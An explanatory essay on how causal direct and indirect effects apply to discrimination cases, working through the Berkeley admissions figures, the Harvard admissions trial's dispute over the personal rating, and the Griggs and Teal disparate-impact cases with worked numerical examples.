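If the departments had treated men's applications as though they came from women, men's admission rate would have risen by 7.1 points. If men had applied to the same departments as women but the departments had still treated them as men, it would have fallen by 14.3 points. The four combinations are:

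| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 44.5% | 30.2% |
| Treated as women | 51.6% | 30.4% |

The direct and indirect effects add up to −7.2 points, about half the total effect. As in the hiring example, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect in the reverse direction. If women applied to departments in the same proportions as men, their admission rate would rise by 21.3 points, from 30.4% to 51.6%, so the total effect is 7.1 − 21.3 = −14.2 points.

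### Why the answer depends on the baseline

With women as the baseline, changing their sex to male but keeping their choice of departments would lower their admission rate from 30.4% to 30.2%. The natural direct effect is −0.1 points, calculated from the unrounded rates. Of the 1,835 women, 555 would get in instead of 557. The same records therefore give a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour or almost none, depending on which sex is the baseline.

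Most of the difference comes from department A, where the admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men. Of the men, 31% applied there, compared with only 6% of the women. The department therefore accounts for 6.2 of the 7.1 points when men's applications are used as the weights, but contributes little when women's are used. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), an article on European discrimination law, also notes that the largest fluctuations are in A, where few women applied.

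Even when department A is left out, men and women in the other five departments would each have an admission rate 1.2 percentage points higher if treated as the other sex. This is possible because many men applied to B, where women had the higher admission rate, and many women applied to C and E, where men had the higher rate.

Freedman and colleagues use a third set of weights, the combined number of applications from men and women to each department. They get an average admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women, and suggest that any bias was against men. The 4-percentage-point difference is a reasonable summary of the table, but it doesn't answer the question that a rejected woman or a rejected man would ask.

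For a rejected woman, as for Anna, the relevant baseline is the female one, which shows no loss on average. A rejected man could cite the 7.1 points, and especially department A, which would have admitted about 168 more of its 825 male applicants at the women's rate. The 7.1 points have a rough 95% margin of error of 5 points either way, compared with 3 points for the female baseline, partly because only 25 women applied to department B.

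The figure of −0.1 also averages effects that point in different directions. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, A would have admitted 22 fewer women, B 1 fewer, D 7 fewer and F 4 fewer, while C would have admitted 17 more and E 15 more. The total loss of 34 and gain of 32 nearly cancel out. The gaps in C and E are small enough to be due to chance, so they are poor evidence of bias against women.

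Bickel and colleagues knew that opposite biases could cancel out in their measure. In one of their examples, the department of machismatics admits 50 too few women and the department of social warfare admits 50 too many, so the net difference across the campus is zero. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the natural direct effect.

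The controlled direct effect avoids this averaging because it gives a separate answer for each department. Pearl and Mackenzie are wary of it because, taken literally, it means assigning everyone to one department. They imagine history faculty baffled by an applicant with top marks in electromagnetic waves and a poor grade in European nationalism. The natural direct effect leaves people in the departments they chose, which is more realistic but brings back the averaging.

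Testing each department separately also raises the risk of a false positive. In the 1975 study, the department with the strongest bias against women had a result that would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000. But among 85 departments, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 6% of the time. An investigator who picked out the worst department and quoted the first figure would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

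### Kruskal's objection

All these calculations assume that no unrecorded factor affects both department choice and admission. William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, challenged that assumption in a letter to Bickel after the article appeared. Pearl and Mackenzie recount the exchange.

Kruskal imagined two departments that admit every man who lives in the state and every woman who lives outside it, and reject everyone else. This rule can produce the same figures as the article's two invented departments. Machismatics would admit 200 of 400 men if 200 lived in the state, and 100 of 200 women if 100 lived outside it. Changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision, yet men and women have the same admission rate in each department.

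Kruskal's rule hides discrimination partly by favouring some women and some men, so that the biases cancel out. A simpler example shows that a confounder can hide discrimination even when every department penalises every woman. Suppose 600 men and 600 women apply to either engineering or English, and half of each sex live in the state. Both departments admit all in-state men, 80% of in-state women, 20% of out-of-state men and no out-of-state women. Being a woman always costs an applicant 20 points. The numbers admitted are:

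| | Engineering | English |
|---|---|---|
| In-state men | 300 of 300 | none applied |
| Out-of-state men | 20 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| In-state women | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Out-of-state women | none applied | 0 of 300 |
| All men | 320 of 400 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All women | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Overall, 60% of men and 40% of women get in. The direct effect is −20 points and the indirect effect is zero, because both departments apply the same rule and an applicant's choice between them doesn't affect the decision. But an analyst who knew only sex, department and decision would find no difference within either department. Pearl's simple formulas would then give a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of −20 points, and the analyst would attribute the whole gap to women's preference for English.

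The comparison is misleading because department choice is a collider, affected by both sex and residence. All the women in engineering live in the state, compared with three-quarters of the men, and this advantage exactly offsets the penalty for being women. The penalty reappears if the analyst also compares applicants with the same residence. In engineering, 100% of in-state men get in but only 80% of in-state women. In English, 20% of out-of-state men get in but no out-of-state women.

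Besides residence, Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as a possible confounder, since it could lead people to apply to a technical department and also help them get in. The 1975 article assumed that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified, without testing this against grades or examination scores. If only unusually well-prepared women applied to department A, a fair committee might have admitted even more than 82% of them. Women's 20-point advantage there, which produces most of the natural direct effect in their favour, could then conceal bias against them.

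Bickel replied that comparing people within a department, the unit that makes the decision, differs from comparing people who share a characteristic that the department uses to decide. He also asked what the two of them meant by bias. His distinction matters when assigning responsibility, but it does not correct the estimate. In the engineering example, each department makes its own decisions, and the comparison within departments is still wrong by 20 points.

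As with hiring, Pearl's diagnosis is that Bickel selected people who had chosen the same department instead of setting everyone's department. If residence is the only confounder, the graph shows that controlling for both department and residence solves the problem. Kruskal had reached the same conclusion with numbers but lacked a general rule for choosing what to control for, and he called the problem "perhaps insoluble".

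Kruskal questioned whether any study based on records alone, rather than a randomised experiment with fake application forms, could clear Berkeley of discrimination. Pearl and Mackenzie write that researchers have since solved this problem. Researchers can now work out which variables an analyst needs, but the six-department table does not contain those variables, so Kruskal's doubt still stands for the 1973 applicants.

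### What the data can show if hidden confounding is possible

Bhadane and colleagues formally tested a version of Kruskal's doubt. They asked whether a model with no direct arrow from sex to admission could produce the data for the six departments, allowing for any unrecorded influence on both department choice and admission. For each department, the test uses four proportions: the shares of all men and of all women who applied there and were admitted, and the shares who applied there and were rejected. The analyst adds the larger of the first two to the larger of the last two. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, no such model fits, and sex must affect admission directly.

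At Berkeley, the largest sum is 0.32, for department C. A model without a direct effect therefore fits the data, but so do models with one, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable".

With applicants spread over six departments, Berkeley could not have failed this test, even by rejecting every woman. Department C received 12% of men's applications and 32% of women's. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, and no other department's sum could have been higher. In principle, some hidden trait could have led every woman to a department that would reject her whatever her sex, and every man to one that would accept him.

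The same approach gives limits for the controlled direct effect in each department. For department A, formulas that Bhadane and colleagues reproduce from earlier work show that the effect of being female could lie between −84 and +80 points. The range is so wide because 94% of the women and 69% of the men never applied to A, so we don't know how they would have fared there. An analyst can narrow it only by measuring the likely hidden factors or by making assumptions about how strongly such a factor could affect applicants' choice of department and chance of admission.

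The question can be undecidable without bias and fairness being equally likely. A trait that could disguise the exclusion of all women would need an implausibly large effect on admission, and most people would reject that explanation immediately. A 5-point penalty hidden by differences in preparation is much easier to believe. The figures for the six departments are good evidence against massive discrimination by admissions committees, but they cannot rule out a moderate amount.

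### Whether department choice excuses the gap

Suppose there was no hidden confounding and women's lower admission rate came from the departments they chose. Whether Berkeley discriminated would still depend on why men and women chose differently.

Pearl and Mackenzie suggest that women may have applied less often to technical departments because these fields required more mathematics or seemed more masculine, or because women had faced discrimination earlier in their education. They argue that these circumstances do not count as discrimination by Berkeley because the university had no control over them. Bickel and his co-authors took much the same view. They did not think women had chosen freely, but they held schools and society responsible rather than the admissions committees.

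Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build a simple model of this explanation. 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to arts and humanities departments, which admit 10%. The university ignores sex, yet it admits 59% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 14 points. They write that using department choice in admissions "might be deemed acceptable", but the model doesn't determine whether it is.

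*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that people can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shapes women's choices, such as socialisation. The paper and Pearl can both be right, because women may have suffered an injustice before they applied and Berkeley may have added nothing to it. A court deciding a claim against the university would need to know what the university itself contributed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social status, so they should not be drawn as separate variables on the graph.

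Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, whose critique Bhadane and colleagues cite, raise the objection that bears most directly on Berkeley. They accept the graph but argue that the path through department choice may itself reflect discrimination. A department might have advertised its courses in a way that discouraged women. Women might also have applied elsewhere because they knew that the department had treated women badly or paid female graduate students less than men. In each case, the department's conduct would produce the arrow from sex to department choice, but the admissions figures could look the same as if it had done nothing to discourage women.

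They also imagine a spiteful administration that cuts the funding of departments popular with women. This would affect the other half of the indirect path, the arrow from department to admission. Women would have a low chance of admission because the university had cut places in the subjects they preferred. The graph describes individual applicants, so it has no variable for the university's budget, and the cuts would appear only as lower admission rates in those departments.

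These possibilities undermine Pearl and Mackenzie's excuse for Berkeley, because lack of control cannot excuse any part of the pattern that Berkeley helped to create. The natural indirect effect of −14.3 points measures how far men's admission rate would fall if they applied where women did, but it does not distinguish women who loved literature from women who had met with hostility in the physics department.

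Some evidence suggests that Berkeley influenced women's choices. UC Berkeley's *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970), by a committee of professors, drew on university records, interviews and surveys. It found that Berkeley admitted women roughly in proportion to their share of formal applications. But many women reported discouragement before they applied, and the professors said the effect of this discouragement was difficult to measure.

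Some departments told female applicants that they preferred "the highly intelligent young man", or that women stood little chance because nobody expected them to finish the degree. Women who enrolled described professors who showed little interest in training them. They also had few female role models, as only 45 women held faculty posts with Academic Senate membership, compared with 1,204 men.

The evidence from UC Berkeley makes it hard to argue that department choice was entirely outside the university's control. It does not show how much of the gap the university caused, because the professors' summary neither names the departments that discouraged women nor counts the women they discouraged. A discouraged woman who applied to a different department is part of the indirect effect, but one who gave up on Berkeley altogether is not among the 12,763 applicants.

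A remark of this kind can also count as direct discrimination if the outcome we study is the advice an applicant receives. When a professor tells a woman not to bother applying, and would have encouraged a man with the same record, sex has a direct effect on the advice. Sex affects admission indirectly, through her decision to apply elsewhere. An analyst who studies only the admission decision would place the professor's conduct on a path that Pearl and Mackenzie treat as permissible.

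Records of students' mathematics preparation and of applications to comparable universities would help separate the explanations. If earlier schooling was responsible, women who had taken the necessary mathematics should have applied to technical departments about as often as men with the same preparation. The 1975 correlation does not test this, because it relates a department's mathematics requirement to how many people it admitted, not to which women applied. If women made up a much smaller share of engineering applicants at Berkeley than at comparable universities, something about Berkeley would be the likely reason.

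An investigator could detect discouragement by comparing the men and women who asked a department about its courses with those who went on to apply. Letters, brochures and interviews with people who dropped out would show what departments had told them. If a department's bad reputation deters women instead, their applications should rise after the department hires female professors or starts to fund its students equally, while applications to similar departments elsewhere stay level.

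The suspicion about funding could be checked against records of budgets and places over time. If departments lost places after more women began to apply, while departments with similar demand and mostly male applicants kept theirs, the administration would need to explain the difference. If the humanities had always had fewer places because their students took longer to graduate, as Bickel and colleagues believed, the shortage would predate any rise in applications from women. Whether the university had a good reason to ration places in that way would remain an open question.

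## The Harvard admissions trial: a mediator produced by the defendant

Harvard College's admissions staff produced one of the mediators between an applicant's race and the admissions decision, whereas Berkeley's applicants chose their own departments. The staff scored each applicant's personal qualities, and on average they gave Asian Americans lower scores than white applicants. When Harvard defended its admissions in court, the two sides' economists disagreed about whether to hold that score fixed.

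Students for Fair Admissions, an organisation whose members included Asian Americans whom Harvard had rejected, sued Harvard in November 2014. It sued under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal money, not Title VII. Harvard is private, so the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause does not bind it directly, but courts apply the Clause's standards to intentional discrimination under Title VI. Private plaintiffs cannot use Title VI to challenge disparate impact.

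The group objected to the advantage that Harvard openly gave Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Harvard penalised Asian Americans compared with white applicants, which Harvard denied. Feingold points out in *SFFA v. Harvard* that public debate tended to blame affirmative action for this alleged penalty, although the accusation was that white applicants were taking the places of better-qualified Asian Americans. The economists' causal dispute mainly concerned the alleged penalty.

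### Two models of the same applicants

Judge Allison Burroughs reviewed the evidence in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019), her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Harvard had provided records of more than 150,000 domestic applicants from six years. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University analysed them for the plaintiff, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed them for Harvard. Both used logistic regression, which estimates how each recorded characteristic changes the odds of admission when the others stay the same.

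| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on the dean's or director's list | Left out | Included |
| Six years of applications | Pooled | Modelled year by year |
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Left out | Included |
| Effect of race can differ for disadvantaged applicants | Yes | No |
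| Estimated effect of being Asian American | Negative, statistically significant | Slightly negative, not significant |

Arcidiacono's data covered 142,728 applicants after he left out athletes and other specially favoured groups. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022), a later article based on the trial evidence, reports that Harvard admitted 5.13% of the Asian Americans in this group and 4.89% of the white applicants. (Josh Kinsler had also worked for the plaintiff.) But 60% of the Asian Americans had one of the top two academic ratings, compared with 45% of the white applicants, and their extracurricular ratings were slightly better too. The plaintiff argued that Harvard should have admitted Asian Americans at an even higher rate. Unlike the gap at Berkeley, which was wide overall and mostly disappeared within departments, the gap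 against Asian Americans at Harvard appeared only when the analyst compared applicants with similar records.

Arcidiacono's best-known figure concerns a male, non-disadvantaged Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission. Courthouse News reported from the trial that his chance would rise to 36% if he were white. A brief by Students for Fair Admissions (2018) gave 34.7%, which matches the 2022 article. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. The model's coefficient for being Asian American is −0.466, so removing it multiplies the odds by e^0.466, or 1.59. This gives odds of 0.53 to 1, or a 34.7% chance. The calculation changes only the applicant's race and keeps his own record, which is the baseline that the question in Carson's case requires.

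Few applicants had close to a 25% chance of admission. Across the 128,422 applicants in the final model, the average effect of being Asian American was −1.02 percentage points, from an admission rate of 5.19%. The effect was −0.02 points for the weaker half of Asian American applicants, whom Harvard almost never admitted, and −6.19 points for the strongest tenth.

When Arcidiacono and colleagues added the personal rating to the model, the average effect shrank to −0.54 points but remained statistically significant. Just under half of the estimated average penalty therefore depends on the rating. With the rating included, the 25% chance of admission rises to 31.7% instead of 34.7%.

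### Where the rating belongs in the graph

Leaving aside what it would mean to change someone's race, we can draw the process with four variables: race, the application file as it reaches Harvard, the personal rating and the decision. The arrows are:

- race → file, because race may affect an applicant's experiences, opportunities and teachers' letters
- file → rating and file → decision
- rating → decision
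- race → rating, if staff would score the same file differently for an applicant of another race
- race → decision, if they would treat the same file and rating differently

If the analyst treats the rating as the mediator, any bias in it counts as part of Pearl's indirect effect. Anna's employer could have hidden its bonus for men by adding the points to their interview scores. An expert who controlled for those scores would then have found no direct effect of sex. Arcidiacono and colleagues warn that accepting such a control would show any institution how to discriminate: "simply create a rating to penalize the targeted group".

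Pearl's formula can handle this if the analyst treats the rating as a step in Harvard's decision and the file as the mediator. The natural direct effect is then the change in outcome when the file stays the same and race changes wherever the staff might take it into account. The district court made a similar distinction when it defined "directly race-caused" as "a cause internal to the Harvard admissions process", as opposed to an effect of race on what the process receives.

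Estimating this effect requires a record of the file's contents, but Harvard's database did not contain the essays or the wording of the letters. The personal rating partly reflects both. Leaving the rating out of the model removes any bias the staff added, but also removes information about applicants that no other variable captures.

### One set of records, several explanations

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian American applicants have the same grades and activities. Staff give a high personal rating to 300 of the white applicants and 200 of the Asian Americans. The admissions committee then admits 20% of applicants with a high rating and 5% of the others, whatever their race.

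| | High rating | Ordinary rating | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants admitted | 60 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |
| Asian Americans admitted | 40 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |

An expert who controls for the rating reports a direct effect of zero. An expert who leaves it out reports −1.5 percentage points.

If 300 white applicants and 200 Asian Americans had files that deserved a high rating, the staff scored everyone correctly. The −1.5 points then come from a difference in the files, and zero is the right answer. But if 300 applicants in each group deserved a high rating, the staff marked down 100 Asian Americans. Each of them had a 15-point lower chance of admission, so the group lost 15 places. The right answer is then −1.5, and controlling for the rating removes all of it.

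The true value could also lie between the two figures or beyond them. If 240 Asian Americans deserved a high rating, the effect of the bias would be −0.6 points. If 350 did, it would be −2.25. Arcidiacono and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, because a group with stronger recorded qualifications is usually stronger in unrecorded ones too.

Controlling for a biased rating can even make a penalty look like an advantage. In the earlier example, staff marked down 100 Asian Americans with strong files. If the committee read the files itself and admitted 10% of these applicants instead of 5%, Harvard would admit 45 of the 800 Asian Americans with ordinary ratings, or 5.6%, compared with 5% of white applicants with the same rating. The rating is a collider here, like the degree in the hiring example, so Asian Americans with ordinary ratings have better files on average than white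 applicants with the same rating.

### Was the rating biased?

Both economists left out Harvard's overall rating because the university acknowledged that race affected it. They therefore agreed that a rating affected by race is a bad control, but disagreed about whether race affected the personal rating. Card's rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* called the personal rating an important factor in admissions and said that excluding it "is not justified". The rating's importance does not show that it was unbiased, because a biased rating can also strongly influence decisions.

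Harvard gave its staff little guidance on the personal rating. *Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono* contrasts the detailed instructions for other ratings with the six short descriptions for the personal rating, which run from "Outstanding" to "Worrisome personal qualities". The Justice Department, which supported the plaintiff, called the rating "vague". Shortly before the trial, Harvard revised its instructions and told staff not to consider race when assigning the personal rating.

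Alumni who interviewed applicants also rated their personal qualities, and gave high scores to about half of both white and Asian American applicants. Harvard's staff gave high scores to 21.3% of white applicants and 17.6% of Asian Americans. The staff's ratings differed more by race than the alumni's did, which is evidence against Harvard, but not decisive evidence, because the staff also relied on letters from teachers and counsellors.

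The gap was wider among the top tenth of applicants by grades and test scores. Of these, 22% of Asian Americans received a high personal rating, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African American applicants. The four groups rank in the same order on the overall rating, in which Harvard openly considered race. This pattern suggests that race influenced the personal rating too. It is better evidence of a preference for African American and Hispanic applicants than of a penalty for Asian Americans compared with white applicants, since Harvard had no acknowledged policy of favouring white applicants.

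Arcidiacono's model of the rating addresses that comparison more directly. In it, an average Asian American has a 17.8% chance of a high rating, which would be 21.6% without the estimated effect of race. Card offered no competing model, and the district court accepted that the gap remained after accounting for any reasonable set of recorded characteristics. Harvard's research office had found a similar gap in 2013, using ten years of data.

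Harvard's best alternative explanation was the recommendation letters. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, about 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Teachers may have been biased, but the court held that Harvard was not responsible for any such bias. Arcidiacono's model included the scores Harvard's staff gave the letters, but a single score can leave out details such as whether a teacher praised a student's courage or only the student's diligence.

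The academic and extracurricular ratings complicated the plaintiff's case because, after similar adjustments, Asian Americans scored higher on them than their records predicted. Arcidiacono attributed at least part of this to strengths that the database did not capture. But unrecorded traits can also explain why a group scores lower than predicted on another rating. Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that adding more characteristics to the model generally shrinks the racial differences in the other ratings but widens them in the personal and overall ratings. That makes bias more likely, though it can't rule out a difference in essays and letters that the added characteristics don't measure.

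A better test would have been to remove the signs of race from a sample of real files, have the same staff rate them again, and compare the new ratings with the old. Names are easy to remove, but an essay about an applicant's family may not make sense without the details that indicate race.

### Other controls that Harvard produced

The staff interview raises the same problem as the personal rating. Arcidiacono (2018), in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono*, objected that only 2.2% of the applicants in Card's data had a staff interview and that Harvard admitted roughly half of those who did. Asian Americans were less likely to get one, partly because Harvard gave these interviews disproportionately to recruited athletes and children of alumni.

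The district court preferred to control for the interview because it seemed to improve an applicant's chances, perhaps by providing an advocate in the admissions office. That is a good reason only if race did not influence who got an interview. If Harvard had offered fewer interviews to Asian Americans because of their race, controlling for interviews would have hidden the effect of this on their admission.

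Parents' occupation is different, because Harvard did not decide what applicants' parents did for a living. Arcidiacono objected that the data were unreliable, because many parents whom Harvard recorded as having low-skill jobs one year would have been recorded as self-employed the next. The court thought Card dealt with this by using a separate model for each year.

### What the district court found

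In September 2019, Burroughs ruled for Harvard on every claim that had gone to trial. She chose Card's statistical model but let the effect of race differ for disadvantaged applicants, as Arcidiacono had. She considered the results with and without the personal rating. The estimated effect of being Asian American was slightly negative in both versions, but statistically significant only without the rating. Its average size was well below one percentage point in both.

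She called that effect slight, while Arcidiacono and his co-authors call theirs substantial. The descriptions differ partly because of units. Harvard admits about one applicant in twenty, so a loss of half a percentage point cuts an applicant's chances by a tenth. Card had also testified that any effect of race on Asian Americans' chances was negligible, according to Courthouse News' *Harvard Defends Admissions Process as Trial Nears End*.

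Burroughs concluded that most of the gap in personal ratings probably came from the letters, applicants' achievements or real differences between applicants. She wrote that nobody had fully explained the gap, and that implicit bias among the staff might have had a small effect. But she found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. The statistics, she wrote, "do not tell 'why'", and the admissions officers had consistently testified that they saw no such discrimination.

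The court treated implicit bias differently from Pearl's definition. If an admissions officer unconsciously rated an Asian American applicant lower than a white applicant with the same file, and the lower rating led to a rejection, race had a direct effect on the decision. Pearl's definition counts that effect regardless of the officer's state of mind, but the court regarded any such effect as unintentional and therefore not enough for the plaintiff to win.

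The court also noted that the plaintiff had not presented a single Asian American who was better qualified than an admitted white applicant on everything Harvard valued. Even Arcidiacono's figures would not have proved an individual case. Of 1,000 applicants like the one in his example, Harvard would reject 750. If treating an applicant as white never turns an admission into a rejection, 97 of those rejected would have been admitted as white applicants. The probability of necessity for any one of them is therefore about 13%, far below the more than 50% a court would need to find that race more likely than not made the difference. According to Students for Fair Admissions, the same model implies that Asian Americans as a group lose about 44 places a year.

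### The Supreme Court's separate ground

A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. In June 2023, the Supreme Court reversed that decision without deciding which economist was right. Its opinion also covered the University of North Carolina. The majority held that both universities' race-conscious admissions programmes violated the Equal Protection Clause, and that Harvard had therefore also violated Title VI. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure, that the programmes counted race against some applicants and relied on stereotypes, and that they had no logical end point.

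Nobody disputed that race had a direct effect on the decisions at issue in that part of the case. Harvard acknowledged giving an advantage to some Black and Hispanic applicants. According to the plaintiff's brief, the chance of admission for the applicant in Arcidiacono's example would have risen from 25% to 75% if he had been Hispanic, and to 95% if he had been African American. The parties disagreed about whether the benefits of a diverse student body justified the advantage. A natural direct effect can measure such a preference, but it does not determine whether the law permits it. Because the majority rejected Harvard's justification, it did not have to decide whether the personal rating was biased.

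## Griggs v. Duke Power: unlawful requirements that use no protected attribute

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, stopped using race openly in 1965 and relied instead on school diplomas and aptitude tests. Far fewer Black than white workers could meet these requirements. In 1971 the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful, although the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind them. Pearl's natural direct effect does not capture this kind of discrimination.

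### The diploma and the tests

The company's Dan River power station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company had employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. It introduced the new requirements in stages:

- In 1955, it began to require a high school diploma for new staff in every department except labour, and for moves from coal handling to the three "inside" departments.
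- In 1965, when it stopped restricting Black workers to the labour department, it required a diploma for moves out of that department too.
- On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began to require new staff outside the labour department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a diploma.
- In September 1965, it let existing staff without a diploma move to an inside department if they passed a test of general intelligence and a test of mechanical comprehension.

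The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have excluded about half of all graduates.

Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The trial court found that the company had discriminated openly before the Act but had since stopped, and held that the Act offered no remedy for the lingering effects. The appeals court disagreed about the remedy and exempted Black employees hired before the requirements existed, because white employees hired at the same time had never had to meet them. It upheld the requirements for everyone else because it saw no discriminatory purpose and the company applied them equally to both races.

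The Supreme Court overturned that last part without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger did not dispute the finding on intent, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But he wrote that Title VII also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer must therefore show that a requirement that has a discriminatory effect is related to the job.

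### A gap with no direct effect

If the lower courts were right about the company's conduct after 1965, the graph has two arrows, race → schooling and schooling → job, and no arrow from race to the job. (They may have been too generous. The company did not move a Black employee out of the labour department until August 1966, five months after workers had complained to the EEOC, and the employee it chose was a high school graduate who had worked there since 1953. The ruling did not depend on this.)

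In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Suppose that race accounts for this whole gap, and that an employer considers every man with a diploma and nobody else. If the employer treated white men's applications as though they came from Black men, it would still consider 34% of them, because their diplomas would not change. The natural direct effect is therefore zero. The natural indirect effect is 12 − 34 = −22 percentage points, which is also the total effect. The choice of baseline doesn't matter, because a diploma has the same effect on whether the employer considers a Black applicant as a white one.

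Burger traced the gap to the inferior education that Black North Carolinians had received in segregated schools, which Duke Power did not run. Pearl and Mackenzie excused Berkeley because it had no control over the reasons for women's choices, and by the same reasoning Duke Power should have won. The Court instead held the company responsible for turning unequal schooling into unequal jobs without a good reason. It did not require the company to make up for the inferior schooling. Burger wrote that the Act does not entitle anyone to a job simply because he has suffered discrimination, and an employer that needs educated workers may insist on them.

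### The three steps of the statutory test

Congress wrote a test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). It has three steps:

1. The plaintiff demonstrates that one of the employer's practices has a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
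3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The U.S. Code (2010) defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. The employer therefore has to convince the court at the second step, whereas under McDonnell Douglas it only has to produce evidence of a reason. Pearl's remark about what "defendants must prove" is closer to the law here, but the employer has to prove that its practice is justified, not that race has no effect.

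For the first step, the plaintiff usually compares the proportion of each group that meets the requirement. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described this step as a threshold showing of "a significant statistical disparity" and nothing more. This disparity differs from a natural indirect effect in three ways.

One way US law differs from Pearl's definition is in how it measures a disparity. Pearl's effects are differences, while federal guidelines from 1978 use a ratio. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the rates for two groups are 4% and 2%, the gap is only 2 points, but the ratio is 50%, so it generally counts as evidence. If the rates are 85% and 70%, the gap is 15 points, but the ratio is 82%, so it usually does not. The census figures for North Carolina give a ratio of 35%.

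The plaintiff also does not have to show why the groups differ. Suppose 80% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants grew up in a region where 20% of pupils of either race earn a diploma, and everyone else grew up in a region where 60% do. Then 28% of Black applicants and 48% of white applicants have diplomas. An analyst who treats region as a confounder would put the indirect effect at zero, because diploma rates within each region do not differ by race. A diploma requirement still excludes a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants, and that disparity is normally enough for the first step.

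Finally, the plaintiff has to identify the practice responsible. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio, a 1989 Supreme Court case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where mostly non-white workers held the cannery jobs and mostly white workers held the others. The Court ruled that this pattern alone was not enough to prove the workers' case, and that they had to show which hiring practices had produced it. Congress overrode the part of the decision that required plaintiffs to prove that a practice had no business justification, but it kept the requirement to identify the practice. An indirect effect through qualifications, by contrast, may combine a diploma requirement, a test and an interview in one figure. Under the statute, a plaintiff can rely on a combined figure only by showing that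 the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis.

The second step has no counterpart in Pearl's formulas. If a hospital laboratory and a warehouse impose the same diploma requirement on the same applicants, the indirect effect is identical, but perhaps only the laboratory can justify the requirement. Pearl's graph ends at the hiring decision, so representing this step would mean adding job performance as a variable. The relationship between schooling and performance does not have to be causal. The EEOC guidelines that Burger relied on called for data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important elements of the work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows likewise asks whether automated hiring tools measure what the job requires.

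Duke Power had no such data. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the quality of its workforce. White employees who had joined before 1955 without diplomas were doing their jobs satisfactorily, and from July 1965 to November 1966 non-graduates were promoted roughly in proportion to their share of the white workforce. Those men had at least ten years' experience and a new recruit would have none, so their record is weaker evidence about new recruits without diplomas. But the company had the burden of justifying the requirements, and it had not studied them.

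An indirect effect is most useful at the third step. Suppose 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants would pass a practical repair test. Replacing the diploma requirement with this test would shrink the indirect effect from −22 points to −6. The plaintiff would still need performance data showing that people who pass the test work as well as people with diplomas.

### When the total effect favours the plaintiffs' group

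Four Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had served as provisional supervisors for almost two years when they failed a written test that they needed to pass to keep the posts. They sued. About a month before the trial, the state chose its permanent supervisors from the candidates who had passed. The Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) gives the numbers:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
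|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% |

Black candidates passed at 68% of the rate of white candidates, below the 80% threshold, even though the state had apparently lowered the pass mark to reduce the gap. But Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate than white candidates, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

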